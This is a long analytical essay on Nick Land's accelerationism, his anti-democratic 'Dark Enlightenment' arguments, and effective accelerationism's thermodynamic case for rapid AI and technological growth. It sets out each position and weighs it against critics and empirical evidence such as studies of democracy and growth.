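# Nick Land, the Dark Enlightenment and effective accelerationism on democracy

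## Land's accelerationism before 2012

Nick Land is a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism as a machine intelligence that builds itself, and who in 2012 published a long essay against democracy. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement for fast, lightly regulated technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, that began online in 2022. The theorist Benjamin Noys writes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that e/acc borrows ideas from Land. According to Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, the technology investor Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking. It is disputed whether the movement also adopted Land's hostility to democracy.

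Accelerationism is a family of views according to which people should speed up the technological and economic processes that capitalism drives, rather than restrain them. Land worked out his own version nearly twenty years before he wrote against democracy. He taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998, and in 2011 Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier collected his essays in *Fanged Noumena*. The essays mix philosophy with science fiction and seldom set out premises and conclusions, so any step-by-step version of his argument is partly a reconstruction.

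### "Accelerate the process"

Land's starting point was *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They describe capitalism as a force that pulls people, goods and customs out of the settled arrangements that held them, which they call deterritorialization. For example, a meal or a day's work that was once part of village or family life becomes something with a price. At the same time, they argue, capitalism keeps creating new constraints, such as the nation and the private family.

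In one passage, Deleuze and Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path is to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to do, or to go further "in the movement of the market" and "accelerate the process", a phrase they take from Nietzsche. Land reprints the passage in his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* and says that the whole of accelerationism was already there. He also calls it a recommendation, which is stronger than the original, because Deleuze and Guattari wrote a series of questions and qualified them with "perhaps".

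Land found an older precedent in Karl Marx, who said in an 1848 speech that he favoured free trade because it breaks up old nationalities, sharpens the conflict between classes and so hastens the revolution. Land also wants to speed up capitalism, but he does not expect a socialist society to follow. In the 2017 essay he holds that intensifying capitalism and destroying it are the same thing, since capitalism consists of constantly destroying its own earlier forms.

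### How the loop runs

Land takes his mechanism for acceleration from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. It turns the heating off when the room gets too warm, and the temperature returns to where it was. In positive feedback, an effect strengthens its own cause, so change speeds up instead of settling. Land thinks that commerce and industry form a positive feedback loop, and that modern history consists mostly of that loop running.

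Land set out most of his accelerationism in *Meltdown*, a talk he gave at Warwick in May 1994. Firms use machines to replace work they would otherwise pay wages for. A firm with a better machine makes the same goods for less, so its rivals have to match it or lose their trade. The saving becomes profit, and competition pushes owners to reinvest it, because an owner who spends it on a country house will fall behind one who buys more machinery. The new machinery raises profit again, and the larger market pays for the next round of invention.

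Nobody in the loop has to want the overall result. Owners benefit, but in Land's account only as long as they maximize profit. In the 1993 essay *Machinic Desire*, Land describes the rich man striving to double his $10 billion as a "servo-mechanism", a part that carries out corrections for a larger machine. Workers are even more plainly replaceable. In 2017 Land summarized the idea in one sentence: "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

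Historians usually explain capitalism through trade, empire, law and labour. As a survey of his work in Epoch Magazine points out, Land does not deny that these things happened, but he treats them as surface effects of the loop.

An engineer will object that positive feedback normally ends in a breakdown, and Land knew the objection. In *Circuitries* (1992) he quotes a textbook which warns that positive feedback, left unchecked, destroys the system it runs in. His answer is to distinguish two kinds of runaway. A short-range runaway only makes a quantity bigger until it collapses, as in an inflation. In a long-range runaway the system redesigns itself as it grows, and survives as something different from what it was. A great deal hangs on capitalism being the long-range kind, and Land mostly asserts that it is. (Effective accelerationism would later look to thermodynamics for a firmer footing.)

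*Meltdown* contains something like a prediction. Land lists the thresholds the process passes through: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. Each gap is half the one before, shrinking from 256 years to one. If the halving continued, infinitely many steps would fit before 2012, whereas ordinary exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Land attaches no measurements to any of these years, and the series failed as a forecast.

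### Capital as an artificial intelligence

*Meltdown* opens with the Earth captured by a "technocapital singularity". Technocapital is Land's term for technology and capital as one self-reinforcing process, and the singularity is the point at which that process escapes human control. A year earlier, in *Machinic Desire*, Land had made the claim he is now most quoted for, that what looks to us like the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ...".

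Much of Land's argument has a fairly sober version. Prices turn technical and commercial problems into quantities that anyone can compare, and money moves towards whatever solves them. No single person does the calculation, so Land locates intelligence in the market itself, inside production, rather than in a planner above it. This process also rewards machines that do more of the thinking, so a growing share of the intelligence sits outside human heads. On this view, artificial intelligence has been assembling itself for centuries, and the laboratory is one of the later places where it appears. It is therefore a mistake to wait for a laboratory to finish building it.

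The phrase "from the future" is harder to explain in ordinary terms. d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, takes it as a near-mystical belief in causes that work backwards in time. It can also be read more mildly, because Land says that such systems steer by outcomes they have not yet reached, which is also true of a thermostat in a cold room. His text supports both readings, and he seems to have liked the ambiguity.

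*Machinic Desire* also explains what it means to call humanity a host. Land borrows a theory of the origin of life from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. The crystals happened to assemble pieces of DNA, which was better at copying itself and eventually no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested that machines might one day replace biological life in the same way. In Land's version, machines do this through capitalism, and humans have the role of the clay.

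*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article in the philosophy journal *Problemos*, grants that Land follows real tendencies of capitalism but finds enough internal contradictions in his account to doubt that capital breaks away from human subjectivity. Prices raise a similar doubt. They carry information about what people will pay for, so it is unclear what a market without people would be calculating. Land would reply that capital manufactures wants as well as goods. *Machinic Desire* compares consumer demand to addiction, a desire that comes from outside and rewires the person who has it. This only partly answers the doubt, because an addict's craving still belongs to a person.

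### Politics as the brake

If the loop is what matters, anything that keeps human life stable is a brake on it. Land calls these brakes, taken together, the human security system. It includes the state, the family and the sense of being a single self, and Land models it on the *polis*, the Greek city-state, with authority passing down from public institutions through the family to the individual. It works by negative feedback, like the thermostat. Regulation and economic planning also belong to it, because a plan ties the future to what its makers knew when they drew it up.

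In *Meltdown*, Land claims that capital slipped out of its owners' control in the late nineteenth century, that governments reacted by trying to manage it, and that their arrangements fell into crisis in the 1980s. He treats fascism and social democracy as two forms of that reaction. He also lists Napoleon's trade system, the Third Reich and the Soviet bloc among the political orders that he says world commerce has wrecked.

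Land's writing from this period hardly mentions democracy. His clearest remark is an aside in *Machinic Desire*, where he says that the ownership of companies is now so scattered that it has become "as vacuously nominal as democratic sovereignty". So already in 1993 he thought that rule by the people was a fiction, about as real as a small shareholder's control over a multinational. He dismissed democracy there without arguing that it does special harm, and he had no other form of government to put in its place. *Meltdown* declares every political institution a target.

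His politics had been different again a few years earlier. According to Mackay and Brassier's introduction, Land argued in a 1988 essay on Kant and capital that free trade and migration would dissolve nations and races if states did not hold them back. He used apartheid South Africa as his model of the modern nation-state and expected a militant feminism to bring it down.

### The bottom-up hopes of the CCRU

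Land did much of this work with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), which formed at Warwick in 1995 around Sadie Plant, a theorist of digital culture who brought a group of graduate students with her from Birmingham. According to *Renegade Academia* (Reynolds, 2009), Plant quit in March 1997 before the paperwork was complete, and Land ran the unit for its last official year. A professor in the philosophy department told Reynolds that, officially, the CCRU had never existed. The group carried on from an office above a shop in Leamington Spa.

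The CCRU's members disliked large corporations about as much as they disliked the state. In *Simon's interview with CCRU (1998)*, Reynolds reports that they were enthusiastic about street markets and other trade that organizes itself from below. They contrasted this with what the theorist Manuel De Landa called "antimarkets", meaning capitalism run from the top down. Plant admired the small businesses around rave music for the same reason.

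Land said much the same in a 1994 BBC documentary, which the magazine *Compact* describes in a profile of him. He declared that societies, companies and computers were all moving away from central command and towards a flat web in which "change moves from the bottom up". *Compact* notes that similar predictions appeared in any issue of *Wired* at the time. In *Meltdown*, despite its menacing tone, Land also describes the forces he welcomes as anti-authoritarian and complains that philosophers have a weakness for despotism.

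The texts are colder in tone than the talk. *Cyberpositive*, an essay that Plant and Land first presented in 1992, calls everything that feeds the runaway process an enemy of mankind, and Reynolds thought it read like a hymn to the market as a disease. Bottom-up order of this kind also differs from democracy, since people in a street market don't vote and aren't bound by a majority. The CCRU wanted control to disperse, which is hard to reconcile with either an elected government or an autocrat.

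Land told *The Guardian* in 1995 that a big upheaval was coming in 1996. Instead, the dot-com crash came a few years later, followed by an internet of social networks that tied people to their offline identities. *Compact* argues that Land remained an accelerationist throughout and changed his mind mainly about what was holding the process back, which he came to identify with the progressive left.

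### The name and the left-wing version

None of these people called themselves accelerationists at the time. Noys coined the term in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), and he meant it as a criticism. His targets, according to the record of his work in REF 2021, the official assessment of British university research, were philosophers of the 1970s who hoped to push capitalism into crisis by speeding up the market. Shaviro (2015), in *Accelerationism Without Accelerationism*, summarizes the position Noys was rejecting as the idea that things must get worse before they can get better. (The word has since acquired another use, among far-right militants who hope that violence will bring about a collapse. That has little to do with Land's loop.)

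Part of the left then adopted the accelerationist label. In *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek call for an "alternative modernity" that they say neoliberalism, the free-market order of recent decades, cannot produce. They want technology to advance and think capitalism now holds it back. Williams criticized Land by name on this point the same year, in e-flux's *Escape Velocities*. He wrote that capitalism no longer delivered the endless innovation it was supposed to, and that the most anyone could hope for was slightly better consumer gadgets, which would leave room for politics again.

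This has aged badly as a description of technology. Land was right in *Meltdown* to back "connectionist" AI, meaning networks that learn for themselves, over systems that follow rules written by people. He now tells Compact that large language models have completely replaced those top-down systems.

Land's own reply to the left relied on a definition of capital. In the 2017 essay he calls the line between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial". He defines capital as whatever keeps social and technical change speeding up, so any left-wing accelerationism that worked would count as capital. This settles the dispute by stipulation. If a planned economy out-invented every market on Earth, Land would have to call the plan capital, and the word would no longer help anyone decide whether to favour markets or planning.

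So people who agree that the process should go faster can want quite different governments, or none. In the most political part of the 2017 essay, Land argues that acceleration shortens the time available for thinking, so that by the time a society begins to discuss what is happening, it is too late to act. That would count against any body that deliberates, whether a parliament, a politburo or a company board. To single out democracy, Land needed a further argument about how voters behave, which he first made in 2012.

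## Land's case against democracy

Land published *The Dark Enlightenment* in 2012 as a series of blog posts. He was living in Shanghai by then and had joined neoreaction, an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian blog movement that the American programmer Curtis Yarvin had started under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. The movement also came to be called the Dark Enlightenment, after Land's essay. Long stretches of the essay quote or paraphrase Yarvin, and much of the rest is satire about zombies, so it is not always clear how much of it states Land's own views.

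He starts from a remark that the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, made in a 2009 discussion among libertarians: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." The philosopher Yuk Hui (2017), in *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, explains that Thiel had given up on reaching freedom through politics and hoped that capitalism would outrun politics in cyberspace, in outer space and on the oceans. Land set out to explain why politics was hopeless. Without the satire, his argument runs roughly like this:

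1. Elected politicians hold power only for a while, so they have reason to plunder the country rather than look after it.
2. Politicians win elections by buying votes, so the state keeps growing.
3. Voting separates people from the consequences of their own choices.
4. Democracy arrives after industrial wealth and lives off it.
5. Nobody can reverse this by voting or persuading, so the only options left are to leave, and to build states that operate as companies.

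### Caretakers and kings

The claim about plunder comes from Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a libertarian economist. Hoppe argues that a king treats the country as his own property, so he exploits it but also wants it to keep its value. An elected politician, he says, has the use of the country for only a few years and does best by taking what he can before he leaves. Land adds that power then passes to the politician's enemies. They will use whatever he leaves in the treasury, and he may even gain if a deferred disaster strikes while they are in office.

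Time preference is economists' term for how strongly someone values the present over the future. Land more or less identifies civilization with falling time preference, as people learn to save, invest and plan. He thinks democracy raises time preference again and is therefore close to "a precise negation of civilization".

Hoppe's comparison holds only if a king expects to keep his throne, and the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that many did. In Slate Star Codex's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), he counts only about thirty of eighty-four Roman emperors as dying of even remotely natural causes. Elizabeth I's family had faced six rebellions in the two generations before her. A ruler who fears murder has a short time horizon too. By Alexander's count, the American presidency had changed hands forty-three times without a violent dispute. He treats the Civil War as a regional secession and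 wrote before a crowd stormed the Capitol in January 2021, but few dynasties come close to that record even if one counts both as violent disputes.

Political parties also differ from Hoppe's tenant because they usually expect to return to power. And there is little direct evidence that democracy makes people impatient. Alexander found that a study one neoreactionary had cited as evidence of rising time preference compared countries rather than periods. Its one comparison over time suggested more patience, since 68% of an American sample chose to wait, compared with about 41% of students in an earlier study. Alexander sensibly doesn't infer a trend from that either.

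Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Land. Alexander was mostly arguing with Michael Anissimov, a blogger who favoured traditional monarchy, and in 2014 he added a note that he no longer endorsed everything in the FAQ. Land uses kings only as a comparison. But if most real kings were as short-sighted as politicians, he can't use that comparison to show that elections are to blame for short-sightedness.

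### Bought votes

Land argues that elections work like natural selection, eliminating thrifty politicians because rivals who hand out more beat them. In his view, politicians can bribe voters most cheaply through debt and inflation, which push the cost into the future, because few voters notice. Land also holds that subsidizing anything produces more of it, so welfare multiplies the problems it treats and increases the demand for more welfare. He concludes: "No democracy could accept this, which means that every democracy will fail."

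Something like this happens in most democracies. Land borrows part of this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who described how organized groups use politics to take a larger share of what others produce. But it is much harder to show that the process has no limit. As Alexander points out, American government debt fell relative to the economy from the Second World War until the 1980s, while the welfare state grew a great deal. That point has weakened since 2013, because federal debt is now roughly as large as the country's yearly output. Voters also sometimes choose austerity. In 2023, Argentines elected Javier Milei, who had campaigned with a chainsaw to symbolize the cuts he planned to make to public spending.

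An older answer is that constitutions exist to restrain majorities. Luke (2021), in *The Dark Enlightenment*, objects that Land ignores how far the American founders shared his suspicion of popular passion and designed a government around it. This is unfair to Land, who quotes Adams, Madison and Hamilton at length on the dangers of democracy. His reply, taken from Yarvin, is that a constitution has only as much authority as the people who interpret it allow. That is a serious worry, but it applies to any rules meant to bind a government.

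### Greece and the missing signal

Land's third claim is closest to his earlier work because it is about feedback. In a market, a person who makes a bad decision soon bears the consequences. Land thinks democracy replaces this quick, local feedback with a slower kind that passes through the whole electorate and spreads the consequences across it. As he puts it, "You decide what you do, but then vote on the consequences."

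Land's example is Greece, which was in a debt crisis as he wrote. Lenders normally charge a country higher interest when it overspends. Greece could borrow on nearly the same terms as Germany because it used the euro, so it never got that warning. Land describes the winning platform in such a country as "Live like Hellenes and pay like Germans".

The Greek crisis is an odd example of democracy, though. Governments created the euro by treaty and deliberately made the European Central Bank independent of voters. The lenders who charged Greece so little interest were mostly private banks and funds. Germany was a democracy with the same currency and had no such crisis. The example shows what happens when a price stops carrying information, which is a good point about currency unions.

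Elections are also a form of feedback. They are slow and crude, but a dictator's subjects may have no way to register a complaint short of revolt. One of Alexander's three reasons why democracies are stable is that people who hate the government can organize a campaign, which is more likely to work than raising an army and does far less damage. Land would have to show that some other kind of large state gives its rulers better feedback, and he relies on the company state as that alternative.

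### Does democracy use up wealth?

Rich countries tend to be democracies, but Land doesn't think democracy made them rich. In his account, industry made some countries rich, wealth brought demands for the vote, and voters then began to spend the wealth that industry had created. "Democracy consumes progress," he writes. This order of events doesn't establish that, because democracy could still add to wealth even if wealth came first. Land's other evidence is an unsourced table of regimes, in which "authoritarian capitalism" typically grows by 5–10% a year and social democracy by 0–3%.

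The table mostly compares poor countries with rich ones. A poor country can grow quickly by copying existing machines and methods, and it slows down as it catches up. Alexander gives the same explanation for the fast growth of Austria-Hungary, which neoreactionaries admire.

A fairer test follows the same country before and after it changes its system of government. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) did this for a panel of countries in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*. They gave each country its own baseline to remove the effect of lasting differences such as geography. They also controlled for the path of its GDP before the change, because dictatorships tend to fall during recessions. Daron Acemoglu told MIT News that a new democracy therefore starts with a weak economy and looks poor for several years. It is not noticeably richer than a nondemocracy after five or six years, but after 25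 it is about 20% richer, which is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The economists checked this result in two other ways. According to Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, which quotes an earlier version covering 1960 to 2010, they used four years of GDP to predict how likely each country was to democratize, then compared countries that democratized with those that almost did. They also used regional waves of democratization, because a country may follow its neighbours for reasons unrelated to its own economy. Both methods gave similar estimates. The gains seem to come from more investment in capital, schooling and health. This fits poorly with Hoppe's picture of the elected ruler as a short-sighted tenant, since all three take years to produce benefits.

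These findings can be disputed because the effects of democracy are hard to separate completely from those of other changes that happen at the same time. Countries often open their markets around the time of their first free elections, and a regional wave of democratization can also bring trade and foreign money, as it did in Eastern Europe after 1989. The findings also changed slightly between versions. Devpolicy's *Democracy and growth* (2014) reports larger gains in countries with more secondary schooling, whereas the published article finds similar effects at different levels of development, but neither version found that democracy harms poor countries.

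Land's defenders could say that the damage lies elsewhere. Isegoria's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), a blog post about Alexander's essay, quotes the neoreactionary blogger Foseti, who sees constant progress in technical fields and decay nearly everywhere else. They could add that fifty years is too short to test for a decline that takes centuries, or that an average over all dictatorships tells us little about Singapore. These are fair points, but defenders who make them concede much of Land's claim that democracy as such feeds on economic growth. In the best test here, democracy usually increases growth.

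### The Cathedral

Land uses Yarvin's idea of the Cathedral to explain why nobody wins an election by pointing out the ruin he says democracy causes. The Cathedral is the universities, media and bureaucracy, which Yarvin says really rule democracies and decide which opinions a respectable person may hold. Yarvin traces their outlook to the radical Puritans of the English Civil War, whose successors carried it to New England and later dropped the belief in God. He calls the result "Universalism" and compares it to a parasite that spreads without anyone being in charge.

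Land therefore considers arguing a waste of time. He thinks every public debate ends up moving opinion to the left and that conservatives exist mainly to lose. He draws on the political scientist Albert O. Hirschman's distinction between voice, which means taking part in a government's decisions, and exit, which means leaving for somewhere else. Land equates democracy with voice and wants exit instead.

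Universities and newspapers do lean left in many countries, and they have influence. The theory goes much further, and it is difficult to test because Land can attribute any expert's disagreement to faith. The Puritan origin of progressive beliefs also proves less than he suggests. Land himself says that people would hold these beliefs for religious reasons even if the beliefs were true, so their origin is not evidence for or against them.

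### The state as a company

Yarvin would replace democracy with neocameralism, which he named after the administrative tradition of Frederick the Great's Prussia. The state becomes a business that owns a country. The first step is to identify who really holds power, including officials, judges, journalists and professors, and give them tradable shares in proportion to that power. Voters might get some too, though Land says their portion would be estimated "with appropriate derision". The shareholders elect a board, the board appoints a chief executive, and the company tries to maximize its long-term profit. Residents are customers under a rule Land sums up as "No voice, free exit", meaning that they have no say in how the company runs the country but can move if they dislike the service.

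Yarvin admits that no country has tried the full version, and offers Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai as the nearest modern examples. They are rich and safe, but picking three successes from all the world's nondemocracies could make almost any system look good. They are also poor examples of a sovereign company, since Singapore holds elections, Dubai belongs to a federation, and Hong Kong has been under British and then Chinese sovereignty. Hui thinks that Land projects onto such Asian cities a shared willingness to give up politics for productivity. He also doubts the Prussian model, because Yarvin calls himself a Jacobite, a supporter of kings by divine right, while Frederick rejected divine right in favour of a social contract and sheltered Voltaire.

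Alexander suggests the Congo Free State as a different precedent. It belonged personally to King Leopold II of Belgium, who ran it for profit with overwhelming force. His agents used forced labour to collect rubber, and between two and fifteen million people died. Critics in Belgium eventually forced him to hand it over to the elected parliament. A neocameralist would answer that the Congolese could not leave, and that a company facing competition would have to treat people better.

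That relies heavily on exit. Leaving a country is harder than switching shops, because a resident may have to sell a house, leave relatives behind, learn a language and find a country willing to admit them. People with money and rare skills can leave most easily, so a profit-seeking state would compete for them and have much less reason to please everyone else. It could also close the border to stop people from leaving.

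An ordinary company must answer to courts and police that it doesn't control, but a sovereign company has no higher authority to constrain it. Land and Yarvin themselves argue against libertarians that nobody can control sovereignty, and that constitutions and divided powers always fail. If so, it is hard to see why a chief executive with an army would step down because the board had voted for it. Yarvin has proposed cryptographic locks on the army's weapons, with the shareholders holding the keys, but this is also a separation of powers, and soldiers can threaten the keyholders.

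Land seems less committed to the scheme than Yarvin was. His list of changes that might revive the West starts with replacing representative democracy with "constitutional republicanism", or something more extreme, followed by a much smaller government and the abolition of central banks. He doesn't expect any of these changes without a catastrophe.

### Race and the "bionic horizon"

More than half of *The Dark Enlightenment* is about race, mostly in the United States. Land presents claims about inherited differences between races, including in intelligence, as harsh truths that liberals have driven out of respectable debate. He attributes the safety of East Asian cities to their populations' heredity, culture or both. He discusses the writer John Derbyshire at length and partly defends him. *National Review* dropped Derbyshire in 2012 over an article that, in effect, advised his children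 to avoid black people. Land criticizes Derbyshire's wording and accepts that a group's average is irrelevant once one knows the individual. He rejects white nationalism and calls identity politics a game for losers.

Land's passages on race are part of his argument against democracy. He uses the taboo on racial claims as his main example of the Cathedral's power over thought. He also treats white flight, the departure of white residents from American inner cities, as a model of exit, because the people who left didn't argue or make demands.

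He offers thin support, mostly news stories, quotations and other people's blogs. He argues that "anybody with more than one child knows that nobody is born equal". This is true of siblings, but it has no bearing on the averages of races. The case for equal votes doesn't depend on equal ability either, because people have a stake in what their government does to them whether they are clever or not.

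The essay ends by turning to the "bionic horizon", the point at which biotechnology lets people redesign themselves so thoroughly that they can no longer be told apart from their technology. Land borrows from the biologist John H. Campbell, who imagined small elites rewriting their own genes and within ten generations leaving humanity as far behind as humans have left apes. Land says this prospect makes the quarrels over race trivial, and that white nationalists who want grandchildren that look like them should "think face tentacles".

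### The Cathedral as the brake

That ending returns to accelerationism, which runs through the whole essay. Land describes modern history as a "self-limiting runaway", in which industry sets off growth that feeds on itself and democracy then diverts the proceeds until growth levels off. In a 2013 blog post that Compact quotes, he told readers to imagine whatever would be needed to prevent a "techno-commercial Singularity", and said that this would turn out to be the Cathedral.

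So Land objects to democracy mainly because it slows down the process by which he thinks capital is becoming intelligent. His secondary objection is that it governs people badly, although most of the 2012 essay is about this. His priorities explain why he could oppose democracy without much enthusiasm for autocrats. He wrote in 2013 that "markets, machines, and monsters" might inspire his side, but hardly rulers of any kind.

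The 2013 formula defines the Cathedral by its effect, much as Land defines capital. If anything that prevents a takeoff counts as the Cathedral, then so does a shortage of electricity. If the formula instead claims that real universities, newspapers and civil servants prevent a takeoff, it can be wrong. The recent history of AI suggests that it was, because American companies built the leading AI models in a country with elections, regulators and all the institutions that Yarvin complained about.

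### Land's later view

Land has conceded part of this. He told Vincent Lê in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)* that neoreactionary despair now seems "a bit overstated". Politics had seemed to him to be destroying capitalism, but large language models have arrived since then.

Land has also changed his mind about China. In 2012 he thought a new modernity centred on China was the most encouraging and plausible future. He now tells Lê that China was extraordinarily good at stopping capitalism for centuries, and that a China without rivals would probably contain it again. He thinks capitalism got started because the city-states of northern Italy could not agree to restrain it.

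Donald Trump's return to office was a bigger surprise. Compact notes the irony that something like the old neoreactionary coalition came close to power through voice, the method it had dismissed. Land told the magazine in late 2025 that he had gone "back to the drawing board". He admitted that he had expected a different near future and did not claim that his predictions had been proved right.

He now describes his position as "paleo-liberalism". In an October 2025 interview with Sobchak, he said that he likes liberalism and fears that mass immigration will undo it, because liberal societies depend on trust and continuity. He means the liberalism of the eighteenth-century Whigs, with secure property, customary law and distant government, which he was already praising in 2012 as the thing democracy had ruined. He still complains to Lê that politicians treat capitalism as a goose that lays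 golden eggs and spend the eggs on other projects.

He also argues for Yarvin's idea of sovereign property, meaning property that its owner can defend without anyone's permission, as a state defends its territory. Ordinary property, in this view, exists by permission, since a government that protects a factory can also seize it. Land's example of hidden sovereign power is the *New York Times*, which he says can make or destroy companies through its influence on politics. Yarvin would quantify that power and let people trade it. Land calls neocameralism one of the century's most amazing intellectual adventures, but he now cares less about Yarvin's answer than about the question behind it, which is how capital can protect itself without relying on voters to elect friendly politicians.

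## What effective accelerationism says, and what it says about democracy

Effective accelerationism came out of the technology industry. In 2022 Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, was posting anonymously on Twitter as Beff Jezos. He thought that spreading pessimism about the future would help make the future worse, so he and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, wrote a manifesto for the opposite view. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and worry a great deal about dangerous AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, among the tech figures who noticed effective accelerationism. Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* identified Verdon in December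 2023, partly from recordings of his voice, and he confirmed it.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points published on the Beff Jezos blog in July 2022, sets out the movement's reasoning. In a December 2023 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon describes these posts as his experiment in applying thermodynamics to society.

### From heat to capitalism

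Verdon begins with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. When energy flows through matter, as sunlight does through a pond, the matter can rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing the energy and shedding it as heat. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. On this account, living things are one such form of matter, and they replicate because more copies use up more energy. Intelligence, in his view, is a faster version of the same process, because an animal that recognizes patterns can find new food without waiting for its descendants to evolve.

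He then describes states and companies as "meta-organisms" made of many people, and civilization as a larger organism made of these meta-organisms. Companies compete for resources, and markets tend to give them to the companies that are useful to civilization. He concludes that capitalism is a form of intelligence, a view credited to Land in a footnote.

Effective accelerationists want to help this process along. Verdon told Forbes that the goal is to increase "the scope and scale of civilization", which he measures by how much energy it produces and consumes. He uses the Kardashev scale, on which a civilization advances from using as much power as the sunlight reaching its planet, to the whole output of its star, to that of a galaxy.

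### What the physics supports

England's work rests on a relation between a process and its exact reverse. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T,

probability of the process ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(Q/kT),

where Q is the heat the process releases and k is a constant of nature. This is where the word "exponentially" comes from. A process that releases ten units of kT is about 22,000 times more likely than the same process run backwards. It explains why a broken glass never reassembles itself, but it doesn't make the glass likely to fall off the shelf.

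Verdon needs to compare different futures, which is harder. England derived a formula for comparing two outcomes, but the heat released is only one of several terms in it. Another is how easily the system can reach each outcome. A log on a cold hearth would give off plenty of heat if it burned, but it can lie there unburned for years. So England's result is that dissipation can help explain why some structures form and last, under particular conditions. He and his collaborators have explored this in simulations of very simple chemical systems, but nobody knows how to work out the formula's terms for an economy.

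Even if the universe did favour whatever burns energy fastest, that wouldn't obviously be civilization. A house fire releases heat much faster than the family living there. Verdon could correctly reply that the family's descendants might one day use the energy of a star, but that is a forecast about the very distant future, and he rejects such forecasts when other people make them. Asked for the probability that AI will kill everyone, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that society is too chaotic for anyone to estimate it, because small uncertainties grow exponentially. In the same conversation, he said that the laws of physics make a better and grander future statistically likely. He defends this by arguing that physics is all we can go on once detailed prediction fails. But the physics he cites doesn't distinguish a grand future with humans in it from one without them.

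### From likely to good

Even if Verdon is right about where things are heading, he needs a further argument to show that people should help. He sometimes compares thermodynamics to gravity, which people must obey whether they believe in it or not. But people build stairs and parachutes to cope with gravity without violating it, so a physical law doesn't determine what people should do. If growth were unavoidable, a regulator could not stop it and there would be no need for a movement. Verdon does say that the tendency is only statistical and that optimism makes the good outcome more likely. That is a sensible answer, but it leaves people with a choice, and they need a reason to choose growth.

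A commenter on the *Notes* illustrated the objection with a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer and explains at length how the nutrients in her body will benefit the ecosystem. Even if the biology is flawless, her family has no reason to accept the doctor's refusal.

Verdon also has a more ordinary reason, which doesn't depend on dissipative adaptation. He thinks consciousness is precious and must spread to survive, and that a civilization that stops growing will decline. On the podcast *The Last Invention* he puts it as "accelerate or die". This gives people a reason to want long-term growth, but someone who thinks careless AI development might end civilization could start from the same values and want to go slower.

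He also thinks energy is a better measure of progress than happiness, because energy is objective and hard to game. It is objective, but a government could game it by heating empty buildings. The *Notes* deal with this by changing the measure without saying so. In the early points, matter converts free energy into entropy, but by the end civilization converts free energy into "utility", which brings back the question of what is useful and to whom.

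Effective accelerationism has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it doesn't matter whether minds run on cells or on chips. Verdon expects intelligence to need non-human bodies to reach the stars. He says not to worry that unconscious machines will replace conscious ones, because consciousness gives an evolutionary advantage, but he offers no evidence for this. By 2023 he was stressing a milder future in which people augment themselves with AI and the market selects for helpful systems, as people once bred dogs from wolves. But if intelligence is what matters, the wishes of a human electorate have no special standing. This removes one common reason for democracy, that people should have a say in what happens to them.

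### Variety and its price

The *Notes* recommend keeping "variance" high, which in practice means letting people try many different products, companies and ways of living. Verdon supports this with a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In Verdon's version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members.

For example, suppose half the business in an industry belongs to firms growing at 2% a year and half to firms growing at 6%. The faster firms gradually take a larger share, so the industry's average growth rate rises from 4% to about 4.04% in the first year. If every firm grew at 4%, there would be no differences to select among, and the average would stay the same.

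This is a decent argument for competition, but it requires each firm to keep its growth rate while the shares shift. Fisher's result covers only the change due to selection on heritable differences, and a worsening environment can cancel that change. More variance isn't always better, because adding hopeless firms to the industry would speed up the improvement in the average only by lowering the average first.

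For AI, the most important condition is that failures stay contained. When a bad restaurant closes, the restaurants next door gain customers. But an AI system that helped somebody make a virus could harm people who had never dealt with the company that built it, and many supporters of regulation worry about this sort of failure. Verdon answers that whoever deploys a system should be liable for what it does, so customers will demand reliable products. That should work for ordinary accidents but less well for a catastrophe, since a company can't pay out more than it owns.

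### The case against planners

Verdon's argument against top-down control is stronger and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. He argues that regulators work from crude models of what a rule will do. They see only part of what is going on, and reports lose detail on the way up. Total surveillance wouldn't solve this, because a model simple enough for officials to understand would still leave out too much. He also argues that a hierarchy is fragile, because corrupting a few people at the top corrupts everything below them.

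The part about missing information resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can gather what millions of people know about their own circumstances. The part about fragility comes from Verdon's work as an engineer. Quantum computers protect information by spreading it over many components, so that damage to one does not destroy it. Verdon contrasts this with OpenAI in November 2023, when a few board members came close to bringing down the company.

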